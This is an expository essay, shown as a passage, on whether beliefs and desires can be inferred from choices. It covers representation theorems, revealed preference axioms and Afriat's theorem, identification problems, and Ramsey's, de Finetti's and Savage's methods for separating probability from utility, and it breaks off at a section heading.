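# Inferring beliefs and desires from actions

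## What would it take to read beliefs and desires from actions?

People explain one another's actions by what the agent believed and wanted. A woman runs to the station because she thinks the train is about to leave and wants to be on it. Inferring beliefs and desires from actions means starting from what someone did, or from everything that person would do, and trying to work out both what they thought likely and what they wanted. Economists attempt this when they estimate tastes from purchases. Decision theorists, who study choice formally, have stated the problem precisely. The problem also matters to philosophers of action, because they disagree about what a desire is and how closely wanting something is connected to trying to get it.

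A man who takes an umbrella as he leaves the house may expect rain and want to stay dry, or he may expect fierce sun and want shade. The two explanations involve opposite beliefs about the weather and different desires, but they account for the umbrella equally well. An onlooker who already knew either what the man wanted or what weather he expected could infer something about the other. An onlooker who knew neither could not tell from the umbrella alone which explanation was right. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004), a paper on the philosopher Frank Ramsey's early attempt to solve this problem, describes the task as separating what beliefs contribute to a choice from what desires contribute.

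### The umbrella in numbers

Decision theorists usually describe such a choice with states, acts and outcomes. A *state* is a way the world may be that the agent does not control, here rain or sun. An *act* is an option open to the agent, here taking the umbrella or leaving it. An *outcome* is what an act yields in a given state, such as a dry walk with an umbrella to carry. Belief then becomes a number from 0 to 1 for each state, the *probability* that the agent gives it, and desire becomes a number for each outcome, its *utility*. To get the *expected utility* of an act, one multiplies the utility of its outcome in each state by the probability of that state and adds up the results:

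EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

On the standard theory, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. The table applies this rule to both explanations of the umbrella, using invented numbers.

| | Rain | Sun | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expects rain, dislikes getting wet** | P = 0.7 | P = 0.3 | |
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 | 3 |
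| **Expects sun, wants shade** | P = 0.1 | P = 0.9 | |
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 8 | 7.7 |
| Leave it | 6 | 2 | 2.4 |

The man who dislikes getting wet finds a walk with an umbrella tolerable in any weather, so taking it is worth 6 to him. He thinks the chance of rain is 0.7, so leaving it is worth 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3, and he takes it. The man who wants shade enjoys a rain shower and hates to burn. He thinks the chance of rain is only 0.1, so taking the umbrella is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.7 to him and leaving it is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4, and he takes it too.

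An onlooker who knew the first man's utilities exactly would still learn little about his forecast from this one act. Taking the umbrella beats leaving it whenever 6 is more than 10 times his probability of sun, which is true for any probability of rain above 0.4. Each choice gives only an inequality, so it takes many choices to estimate his probability precisely.

### Why utility has no zero and no unit

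Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed to get numbers like the 6 and the 10 from lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two, and vary the odds until she does not care which she gets. If that happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's value to her is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, or 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

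But someone else could have set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, and then Bangkok would come out at 4. Nothing in her choices favours either scale. The second scale is the first multiplied by 4, plus 1, and any other positive multiplier and any other added constant would fit her choices equally well. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise have different zeros and different-sized degrees, and neither is more correct than the other.

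This freedom is harmless because it never changes which act has the highest expected utility. If we multiply the utilities of the man who dislikes getting wet by 4 and add 1, his two expected utilities go from 6 and 3 to 25 and 13, but he still takes the umbrella, and he would make every other choice as before. Every change of scale preserves the ratios between gaps, such as Bangkok's place three quarters of the way up, and those ratios are all anyone needs to predict a choice.

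The observer has no further freedom in choosing the numbers, though, because expected utility depends on the gaps between them as well as their order. If an observer knew only the order of someone's outcomes and used any numbers that kept it, the choice of numbers could change which gamble came out ahead. For example, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 average of an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the second gamble now averages 5 and beats the first.

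The missing zero and unit do matter when utility is also used to compare people. Two travellers can agree on every choice among the three cities and every lottery over them, even though one is delighted with Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad of the three. Dietrich and List (2016) make the same point in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, saying that the lack of a fixed zero and unit would be a problem only for someone who wanted utilities to measure satisfaction or well-being.

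### Too little data, or the wrong kind

The problem in the umbrella case is partly a lack of evidence. We could get more by offering the man a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if it is sunny. He should bet on the weather he expects, as long as £10 is worth the same to him in either weather.

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, shows how experimenters misread offers in the ultimatum game. In this game a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimental economists had taken as evidence that people widely prefer fairness. Manski considered six types of proposer, each with one of two desires and one of three expectations. Some care only about their own payoff, while others care equally about both players' (their utility is the product of the two payoffs). The expectations differ in how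 fast the chance of acceptance rises with the size of the offer. Four of the six types offer exactly half, and two of those four are purely selfish. For example, suppose a selfish proposer has $10 to divide and thinks that each dollar offered adds a tenth to the chance of acceptance. He can expect 0.5 × $5 = $2.50 if he offers $5, but only $2.40 if he offers $4 or $6, so he offers half because he thinks a smaller offer is too likely to be refused.

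More choices would help here too. If the responder could not refuse, the selfish proposer should offer nothing, while the fair-minded one should still offer half.

A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data would be consistent with only one value of it. The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, split inference into two steps: from observations to the probability distribution behind them, and from that distribution to the quantities that describe people's economic behaviour. More observations help only with the first step. Koopmans called the second the "identification problem". Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, similarly describes studying identification as asking what a researcher could conclude from a sample of unlimited size.

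Two explanations are *observationally equivalent* if they agree on everything anyone could observe. *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008) calls a feature of an explanation identifiable if every observationally equivalent explanation shares it. In the holiday example, the choices identify Bangkok's position between the other two cities, because every scale that fits the choices agrees on it. But the number 3/4 for Bangkok is not identifiable, because another scale fits the choices equally well and assigns it 4.

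Even with enough choices, we cannot always read a person's beliefs and desires from his actions, because more than the scale of his utilities is left open. Suppose the man who gives rain a probability of 0.7 has a rival who gives it only 0.4, but to whom everything that happens in the rain matters 1.75 times as much and everything that happens in the sun half as much. For the rival, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 6, and leaving it has 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3, exactly the figures in the table. The two men also agree on the value of any other act, because each change in a probability cancels against the change in the utilities it multiplies. In the £10 bet, the rival bets on rain although he thinks sun more likely, because money in the rain is worth so much more to him. The men disagree about whether it will probably rain, but no further choice among acts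 of this kind, real or hypothetical, will distinguish them. It may well be true that nobody values money the way the rival does, but that is an assumption about desires that we did not get from the choices.

### What a representation theorem proves

Much of the confidence that choices can reveal beliefs and desires rests on mathematical results called *representation theorems*. The simplest concerns a finite list of options. Suppose someone can compare any two of them (*completeness*), and whenever she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A (*transitivity*). Then we can give each option a number so that she prefers one option to another exactly when its number is higher. Von Neumann and Morgenstern added two conditions on preferences between lotteries with known odds, and derived utilities that are fixed except for their zero and unit.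 In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both utilities and a single probability function without assuming known odds.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, describe the general form of a representation theorem. If an agent's preferences obey certain constraints, they can be represented as the result of maximising expected utility with a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of scale. This is striking because the theorem derives numbers for belief and desire from comparisons. But it is easy to read more into such a theorem than Savage or anyone else proved.

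First, the result holds only under a condition that people violate. In the best-known example, due to the French economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utilities fit both preferences. Once we cancel what the options in each pair have in common, the first preference requires 34 times the utility of $2,400 to exceed 33 times the utility of $2,500 plus the utility of nothing, and the second requires the reverse. For such people the theorem yields no beliefs and desires, at least if we describe the prizes only as sums of money.

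The probabilities are unique only if we assume that belief takes the form of a probability and that the agent combines it with utility by the usual rule. Elliott's draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* considers rescaled alternatives such as 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10 where probability runs from 0 to 1. An agent with beliefs on that scale, who subtracts 1 and divides by 9 before weighing up utilities, ranks every act just as the ordinary maximiser does. No observed choice rules out this alternative, which may look like a change of notation. It is excluded by a decision about how to write the theory down.

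Meacham and Weisberg mainly object that a representation can be accurate about an agent's choices but false of the agent. For example, one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, though it is a machine. In their other example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now thinks that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, yet he prefers another plan that would keep her safe. Because his preferences are unchanged, the theorem still assigns him the beliefs and desires he had before the blow, which he no longer has.

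Many readers will object that such a Holmes is impossible, because believing and wanting partly consist in being disposed to act accordingly. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this objection, and their reply seems right. There may be such a connection, they say, but it is an extra assumption about minds, and anyone who relies on it has to defend it on its own merits.

### Three questions that run together

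The phrase "choices reveal preferences" can express at least three claims, and people who argue about it often slide from one to another.

One requirement is that choices fix a ranking of options. Dietrich and List note that in the easiest case, with no risk and very orderly choices, exactly one ranking fits. But choices may not be this orderly. They discuss Amartya Sen's example of a polite dinner guest who takes the medium apple from a bowl with a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when only the medium and small are left. No ranking based only on the apples themselves fits both choices, though one that also depends on what else was in the bowl might.

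A stronger claim is that choices are enough to identify beliefs and desires separately. One can accept the claim about rankings without accepting this one. The umbrella man ranks taking the umbrella above leaving it on every explanation considered so far, but the explanations differ over what he expects and what he wants. Economists have mostly avoided this difficulty by assuming that people's expectations are correct, which leaves only desires to infer. Manski argued at length against this practice in a 2004 article and proposed asking people for their probabilities and using the answers alongside their choices. Koşar and O'Dea review a growing body of work that does so.

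The remaining claim is that choices fix a state of mind. For some economists a preference is only a pattern of choice, while most philosophers take it to be a judgment that explains the pattern. The limits of the evidence don't settle this disagreement. Dietrich and List point out that archaeologists have pots and broken tools for evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, there may be a fact about why the guest took the small apple even if none of his choices could settle it, and he might be able to say what it was.

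## What do choices reveal when beliefs are taken for granted?

If economists assume that shoppers know what they are buying, they can leave out belief and study preference alone. In 1938 Paul Samuelson hoped to leave out preference too, at least as a state of mind. He wanted a theory of the consumer "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Rationality*). Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, suggests that Samuelson's main reason was a widespread view that nobody could measure utility. Prices and purchases, however, are observable. In Samuelson's approach, now called *revealed preference theory*, economists work out what pattern purchases must follow if they come from a stable ranking of goods.

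### The weak, strong and generalised axioms

On Samuelson's approach, a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the bundle she bought. The *weak axiom of revealed preference* requires that she never buy the other bundle when she could afford the first, but the shopper in this table does.

| | 2 loaves, 4 bottles of milk | 4 loaves, 2 bottles of milk | She buys |
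|---|---|---|---|
| Monday (bread £1, milk £2) | £10 | £8 | 2 loaves, 4 bottles |
| Tuesday (bread £2, milk £1) | £8 | £10 | 4 loaves, 2 bottles |

Each day she spends £10 on one bundle when the other costs £8. If she prefers more to less, no ranking of the bundles fits both purchases. Liking the two bundles equally wouldn't explain her choices either, because on either day she could have bought the cheaper one and spent the remaining £2 on extra bread or milk.

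The weak axiom compares bundles two at a time, so it can miss circular choices. Someone might buy A when she could afford B, B when she could afford C, and C when she could afford A, without ever reversing a choice between two of them. Offering her only A, B and C would expose the inconsistency, because whichever she took would conflict with one of her earlier choices. But a shopper never gets such a menu, since any budget that covers those three bundles also covers countless others. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker solved this problem with the *strong axiom*, which rules out circles of any length. Beck notes that with this addition, the theory based on purchases has the same implications for demand as the older theory based on a ranking.

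The *generalised axiom* also rules out such circles, but it allows ties, where several bundles are equally good. Suppose a chain of purchases leads from A to B, and each time the shopper bought one bundle, she could have afforded the next. Then on the day she buys B, A must cost at least as much as B. The bread and milk shopper fails this test too, because on Monday she bought the milk-heavy bundle when she could afford the other, and on Tuesday she bought the other when the milk-heavy one was £2 cheaper.

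### What Afriat's theorem delivers

Real records contain a limited number of purchases. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of prices and purchases satisfies the generalised axiom exactly when some utility function fits it. The function must value each bundle the buyer chose at least as highly as anything else she could afford that day, and it must rise as quantities rise. Without the second condition, any list of purchases would fit a function that values all bundles equally.

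Afriat also showed how to construct the function. Call the prices on day i *pᵢ* and the bundle bought that day *xᵢ*. We look for a number *Uᵢ* for each bundle and a positive number *λᵢ* for each day, roughly the value of an extra pound, such that for every pair of days:

Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·xⱼ − pᵢ·xᵢ)

The bracket is how much more the bundle from day j would have cost on day i than the bundle she bought that day. If it would have cost less, it must get a lower number. Such numbers exist exactly when the generalised axiom holds. They don't exist for the bread and milk shopper, because each of her two bundles would need a lower number than the other. When they exist, we can give any bundle *x* the smallest value of Uᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·x − pᵢ·xᵢ) over all the days.

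For example, another shopper faces the same prices and also has £10 a day. She buys 5 loaves and 2½ bottles on Monday, and 2½ loaves and 5 bottles on Tuesday. Each day the bundle she didn't buy would have cost £12.50, so her choices satisfy the axiom. We can set both *U*s to 0 and both *λ*s to 1. Afriat's function then values a bundle at the lower of its costs at Monday's and Tuesday's prices, minus 10. Multiplying the number of loaves by the number of bottles gives another function that fits her purchases equally well. But the two functions rank a bundle of 9 loaves and 1 bottle differently. Multiplication gives it 9, below the 12.5 for Monday's bundle, while Afriat's function gives it 1, above the 0 for Monday's bundle. She could not have afforded the 9 loaves and 1 bottle on either day, so her purchases don't show whether she prefers them to what she bought on Monday.

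The theorem therefore guarantees that some ranking fits her purchases, and more purchases would narrow the possible rankings. On the strict reading of the theory, a ranking only redescribes the choices we have seen. Blume and Easley say that, on this reading, past consistency implies nothing about a new set of options. In practice, as Beck describes, economists choose a family of utility functions, estimate which member best fits the observed choices, and use it to predict other choices. That's sensible, but picking a family means assuming something about what people want.

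### The same purchases with a different belief

The bread and milk shopper may have had the same tastes all along. Suppose she values a bundle at the number of loaves times the fourth power of the number of good bottles, and on Tuesday she believed that all but two of the shop's bottles had spoiled. On Monday, 2 loaves and 4 bottles are worth 2 × 4⁴ = 512 to her, and 4 loaves and 2 bottles are worth 4 × 2⁴ = 64. On Tuesday she expects two good bottles from either bundle, so the milk-heavy one is worth 2 × 2⁴ = 32 and the bread-heavy one is still worth 64. Each purchase was the best that £10 could buy given what she believed, whether or not she was right about the milk.

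This explanation of the violation works too easily, because if we can assign her a new belief about the goods every day, the axioms are compatible with any purchases. The axioms test her consistency only if we have independent reason to think that her beliefs stayed the same, or know how they changed.

### An experiment with 1,182 people

An experimenter can try to keep beliefs fixed by telling participants what they need to know. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) tested the generalised axiom on 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions online. In each, they divided points between two accounts, and a line on the screen showed how many points in one account they had to give up for a point in the other. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 decisions and paid out one of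 its two accounts, with both equally likely, at €0.25 a point.

Few people are perfectly consistent, so the researchers measured how far each person fell short, using an index that Afriat proposed in 1972. It is based on how much a person's budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. The bread and milk shopper would score 0.8, because if we cut each £10 budget to £8, the bundle she rejected is no longer strictly cheaper. The average score was 0.881, so budgets needed to shrink by about 12% on average. Younger people scored about 5 percentage points higher than older people, and people with high incomes about 3 points higher than those with low incomes.

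The researchers also compared these scores with household wealth. Among households with similar incomes, education and other characteristics, those in which the person managing the finances scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth. This is a correlation, but it remained after they controlled for other likely explanations. It suggests that the scores reflect something about how people make decisions outside the experiment.

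A high score doesn't show that someone chose well, though. A person who always put every point into the first account, even when points in the second were cheaper, would score a perfect 1. Choi and colleagues considered this an error because the accounts were equally likely to pay out. To detect it, they added a mirror image of every decision to each person's choices, with the prices and the division of points swapped between the accounts, and the average score fell to 0.733.

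But this stricter test also assumes that participants believed the odds they were given. Someone convinced that the computer would pay out the first account would sensibly put everything there, yet her mistaken belief would lower her score as if her choices were at fault. This extreme case was rare, since only 29 people put nearly everything into the same account every time. Milder doubts about the odds, if they stayed the same throughout, could also lower a person's score on the stricter test without lowering it on the original one.

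### Romeo in the tomb

The philosopher Daniel Hausman concluded in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference, because choices depend on beliefs. He develops the argument in a later chapter, *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, with the example of *Romeo and Juliet*. Juliet has taken a potion that makes her appear dead. Romeo thinks she is dead and kills himself with poison, although he could have waited and eloped with her. He would have preferred to elope, and chose death only because he thought eloping was no longer possible. But if people prefer whatever they choose from the options they really have, his choice would mean that he preferred death to eloping with Juliet.

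A defender could reply that economists use "preference" in a technical sense, and that in this sense Romeo did prefer death. Hausman accepts that economists may define their terms as they like, but argues that they don't actually use this definition. His example is the rise in private prison shares when Donald Trump was elected, after Hillary Clinton had proposed closing such prisons. An economist explains the rise by saying that investors want higher returns and came to believe that these shares would provide them. Investors can't simply choose a higher return, only which shares to buy, so the explanation depends on a belief and on a preference that is not itself a choice.

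The doctrine also has trouble with preferences about options that people never face. King Charles may have a view on whether the United States should stay in NATO, but he doesn't get to decide. A defender can say that his preference is what he would choose if he could. Hausman replies that a hypothetical choice is no easier to observe than a preference, and that we still need to know the king's beliefs to predict it. If we gave him a blue button that kept the United States in NATO and a red one that took it out, we could not predict which he would press without knowing what he thought the buttons did.

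Amartya Sen's objections apply even when people's beliefs are correct. In articles from 1971 and 1973, he asked how an observer could distinguish preference from indifference after seeing only a few choices. Someone who takes tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday may like them equally, may have changed her mind, or may be inconsistent. Sen also argued that people sometimes act from *commitment*, doing what they have promised when they would rather do something else. Economists usually reply that a person's preferences already include everything that influences a choice, apart from beliefs and constraints. Hausman describes Bonnie, who stays at home because she promised to babysit. Most people would say she would prefer to be out with her friends, but an economist would say that, all things considered, she prefers to stay at home. On this view her preference matches her choice, but it is a poor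 guide to what she would enjoy.

### What the defenders save

Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) accepts that economists need to know something about beliefs, but denies that this makes preferences mental states. Suppose Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Thoma proposes describing Sam's options as Sam sees them, including any feature she believes an option has if believing otherwise would change her choice. Under such descriptions, Sam chose what she took to be avocado cream, and Romeo's options did not include eloping with a living Juliet. The shopper chose between different things on Monday and Tuesday, so she did not contradict herself. A preference can still be just a pattern of choice among options described this way.

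Thoma's defence preserves the claim that preferences are patterns of choice, but not the stronger claim that choices supply all the evidence an economist needs, since someone first has to find out what Sam thought she was eating. Hausman objects that on this proposal we cannot even observe which option Sam chose without information about her beliefs. He is right, and this is a serious problem for anyone who, like Samuelson, adopted the doctrine to avoid unobservable things.

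Beck raises a different objection, that Thoma has brought motives back under another name. He argues that the believed features that matter to a choice are the ones the person's preferences respond to. This seems too quick to me as a criticism of her test, which only requires us to see whether a choice changes when a belief changes. We could do that without first knowing why the choice changed, although we would still need a way to find out what the person believed.

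In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2019) answers a separate objection, that a pattern of choice cannot explain the choices that make it up. She argues that an explanation can succeed by bringing many facts under one pattern, without identifying a cause. If she is right, economists can treat preferences as patterns of choice and still use them in explanations. But her argument doesn't help anyone infer what Romeo wanted, because the difficulty there is his false belief.

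None of these disputes undermines the ordinary practice of inferring preferences from choices and assumptions about belief, which Hausman says nobody doubts. The beliefs we attribute to a person need not be true, as an example in *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences* shows. After six heads in a row, a man arranges to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails in a row, he arranges the opposite. If he knows that the coin is fair, both arrangements give him the same chance of each fruit, so we can't tell from his choices which he prefers. But if he believes the gambler's fallacy, that a run is likely to end, we can conclude that he prefers blueberries.

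### What a move in a game shows

As in the ultimatum game, a player's move depends partly on what she expects others to do. Hausman's example is Darcy's proposal to Elizabeth in *Pride and Prejudice*, which she refuses. Darcy most wants her to accept, but he would rather not propose than be refused. If we assumed that he correctly foresaw her answer, we would have to conclude that he preferred being refused to not proposing. No choice of his could directly reveal that he prefers acceptance to refusal, because Elizabeth makes that choice.

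The Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard two-person game, provides a numerical example of the problem. Adam and Eve each choose between cooperating (Dove) and not cooperating (Hawk), without knowing what the other will do. The table's first two rows give Adam's utilities as they appear in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen 2011). The next two rows give the utilities of a different Adam, who would rather cooperate with a cooperative Eve than take advantage of her. Both Adams think there is a 0.3 chance that Eve will play Dove.

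| | Eve plays Dove (0.3) | Eve plays Hawk (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would rather exploit Eve** | | | |
| Adam plays Dove | 3 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Adam plays Hawk | 4 | 2 | 2.6 |
| **Would rather cooperate** | | | |
| Adam plays Dove | 4 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Adam plays Hawk | 3 | 2 | 2.3 |

Both men play Hawk. The first would do so whatever he expected of Eve, because Hawk is always worth 1 more to him. Game theorists call such a strategy *dominant*. The second plays Hawk only because he doesn't trust Eve, and he would switch to Dove if he thought she was more likely than not to play Dove. An observer who sees Adam play Hawk cannot tell which man he is, even knowing that he gives Eve a 0.3 chance of playing Dove. If the observer knew that Adam gave her a 0.8 chance and still saw him play Hawk, the observer could conclude that he was the first man.

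The game theorist Ken Binmore defends a revealed-preference reading of such utilities by changing what we observe. We ask what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had already chosen Dove, and what he would do if he knew that she had chosen Hawk. These questions remove his uncertainty about Eve's choice, and they do distinguish the two men, because only the first would play Hawk if he knew that Eve had chosen Dove.

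Lehtinen objects that these are no longer choices in the original game, where Adam has to move without knowing what Eve has done. He also points out that neither player can choose between some of the outcomes. For example, Adam cannot choose mutual cooperation over mutual Hawk, although both versions of Adam would prefer it. Binmore's questions therefore let us learn about Adam's preferences from choices outside the game, provided he believes what we tell him about Eve. They do not show that his move in the game itself reveals those preferences.

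Another approach, which Manski proposed, is to ask people what they expect. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, asked people several times how they thought their opponents would behave in the same game, without telling them any results in between. Most people's answers varied, and the researchers argue that neither learning nor measurement error can account for this. In their model, variation in beliefs was as important for explaining the data as variation in what people did given their beliefs. So a player may make different moves because her expectations have changed, even if the game and her preferences have stayed the same.

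## How can bets measure belief and desire separately?

The most a person would pay for a bet depends on both how likely she thinks she is to win and how much money matters to her. Someone who would pay up to £70 for a ticket worth £100 if it rains might therefore give rain a probability other than 0.7. It is hard to work out from her bets how much money matters to her unless we already know her beliefs. Ramsey in 1926 and Savage in 1954 showed different ways to derive separate numbers for belief and desire from preferences between bets, provided that the prizes meet certain conditions.

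### De Finetti's betting quotients

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti based a theory of probability on simple bets for money. We ask someone to name a price for the £100 rain ticket, and an opponent then decides whether she has to buy or sell the ticket at that price. This gives her a reason to name the price at which she is equally willing to buy or sell. That price divided by the prize is her *betting quotient* for rain, and de Finetti treated it as her probability. To avoid a sure loss, her quotients for rain and no rain must add up to 1. If she prices the rain ticket at £70 and a £100 ticket on no rain at £40, the opponent can sell her both for £110, and she will get back only £100 whether or not it rains.

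The quotient equals her belief only if utility is linear in money, meaning that every extra pound adds the same utility however much she already has. Baccelli (2015) writes in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that de Finetti could identify people's beliefs provided they were risk-neutral. Suppose that the utility of £x to a man is √x, and that he owns nothing but a rain ticket. He gives rain a probability of 0.7, so the ticket has an expected utility of 0.7 × √100 = 7, the same as £49 for certain. If he sold it for £49, an observer who assumed linear utility would conclude that he gave rain a probability of 0.49. If he owned only a ticket on no rain, he would sell it for £9, and the observer would infer a probability of 0.09. The two inferred probabilities don't add up to 1.

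The error shrinks when the stakes are small compared with what the person already has. If the same man had £10,000 in the bank, he would want about £69.95 for the rain ticket. But we need to know something about his desires to judge which stakes are small enough. Ramsey also worried that some people enjoy or dislike betting, and that offering someone a bet may change their opinion.

### Ramsey's method, step by step

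Ramsey proposed finding a bet that the person thinks she is equally likely to win or lose, using it to measure her utilities, and then using those utilities to measure all her other beliefs. He only sketched the method, which *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality* (Elliott 2017) reconstructs in detail. The method starts from her preferences between outcomes and between gambles that give one outcome if a proposition is true and another if it is false. The outcomes are whole courses of events, so the method doesn't depend on how she values money.

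Take the traveller who prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam. We look for a proposition that she doesn't care about in itself, such as that a certain coin will land heads, and offer her two gambles. One gives her Cardiff if the coin lands heads and Amsterdam if it lands tails, and the other gives her the reverse. If she is indifferent between them, her probability *h* for heads must satisfy this equation:

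h × u(Cardiff) + (1 − h) × u(Amsterdam) = h × u(Amsterdam) + (1 − h) × u(Cardiff)

The two cities have different utilities, so the equation holds only if *h* is ½. We have measured one of her beliefs without knowing how much she prefers Cardiff.

Ramsey called a proposition *ethically neutral* if the agent does not care whether it is true. Elliott illustrates why this matters with a choice between a puppy and a kitten, and the proposition that puppies spread disease but kittens do not. Someone might think this proposition is as likely to be true as false, yet dislike a gamble that gives her the puppy if it is true, because the puppy would then be a worse pet.

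The coin now lets us compare gaps in utility. Suppose she is indifferent between getting *w* if heads and *z* if tails, and getting *x* if heads and *y* if tails. Each outcome has a probability of ½, so u(w) + u(z) = u(x) + u(y), and therefore

u(w) − u(x) = u(y) − u(z)

If *x* and *y* are the same outcome, it lies halfway between *w* and *z*. We can set Cardiff at 100 and Amsterdam at 0, and look for an outcome that she likes as much as a coin toss between them. Its utility is 50. An outcome she likes as much as a toss between that one and Cardiff has a utility of 75, which is Bangkok's utility on this scale. After five rounds of halving, the marks on the scale are about 3 points apart, and we can continue until they are as close as we like. In the earlier holiday example we needed a lottery with known odds to place Bangkok, but here we need only a coin that she treats as even.

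With the scale in place, we can measure her belief in any other proposition *q*. Suppose an outcome worth 70 for certain is exactly as good to her as a gamble that gives her an outcome worth 100 if *q* is true and one worth 0 if it is false. Then

100 × P(q) + 0 × (1 − P(q)) = 70

and her probability for *q* is 0.7. In general, if a sure outcome worth *a* is as good as a gamble that yields *b* if *q* is true and *c* if it is false, her probability is (a − c) / (b − c). This is a ratio between gaps in utility, so it does not depend on the scale we chose.

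It doesn't matter at this stage whether she cares about *q* itself, as long as we describe the prizes fully. If *q* is that her sister will recover from an illness, the outcome worth 100 must include her sister recovering, and the outcome worth 0 must include her sister not recovering.

### What Ramsey had to assume

The last step works only if the answer does not depend on the prizes. If different prizes gave 0.6 for the same proposition, the method would not have found a single degree of belief. For each gamble, there must also be a sure outcome that is exactly as good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, the definition presupposes that a person's probabilities for a proposition and its negation add up to 1. Ramsey listed eight axioms for measuring utility but did not prove that they were enough, though Elliott thinks that something close to them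 should be.

Critics have mostly attacked ethical neutrality. The philosopher Howard Sobel argued that almost nobody is neutral even about whether Dan Quayle, the former US vice-president, has an even number of hairs on his head, because in some possible worlds they have bet on it. Elliott replies that Ramsey compares worlds that differ only in the truth of the proposition, so the winnings would be the same in both. He thinks the main problem is that Ramsey's definition relies on *logical atomism*, the theory that the world consists of elementary facts, any of which could change while the others stayed the same. Few philosophers now accept this theory, and Elliott proves new theorems that do not require ethically neutral propositions. The problem seems small for practical measurement, since most people care very little how a stranger's coin lands.

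Offering someone a whole course of events is harder. Ramsey imagined that we had "the power of the Almighty" and could convince the subject of it. Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory does without such gambles, objected that convincing her would drastically change the beliefs we wanted to measure. One reply, which Elliott takes from Richard Bradley, is to ask her to choose as if the options were available, but this relies on her understanding and following an instruction. The philosopher Donald Davidson rejected Ramsey's method for a similar reason. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that, in his view, we have to describe the gambles in sentences the person understands, so we can't use them to interpret someone whose language we don't yet know.

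Ramsey soon gave up the psychological reading of his numbers. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treated them instead as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

### Savage's acts and axioms

Savage worked in the opposite order, deriving probabilities first and then utilities. He defined an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Gaifman and Liu (2015) retell his best-known example in *Context-Dependent Utilities*. John's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelet. John is finishing the omelet and does not know whether the sixth egg is good.

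| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

If John is nearly sure that the egg is good and hates washing up, he will break it into the bowl. We can learn something about his beliefs and desires from how he ranks these three acts, but not enough to determine them. Savage therefore assumed preferences over a vast range of acts, including every act that combines one act's outcomes in some states with another act's outcomes in the rest. He then required these preferences to satisfy seven axioms, which he called postulates.

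| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | She can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive. |
| 2 | If two acts have the same outcome in some states, it makes no difference to her preference what that shared outcome is. |
| 3 | If she prefers one outcome to another, she prefers it given any event that she does not treat as impossible. |
| 4 | Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. |
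| 5 | She is not indifferent between all outcomes. |
| 6 | If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into a finite number of events, each so unlikely that changing an outcome in just one of them would not reverse her preference. |
| 7 | If she likes an act at least as much as every outcome another act could yield, she likes it at least as much as that other act, and likewise in reverse. |

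People who choose as Allais described violate the second axiom, because changing what the two options have in common reverses their preference. The seventh axiom matters only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

### From bets to probabilities

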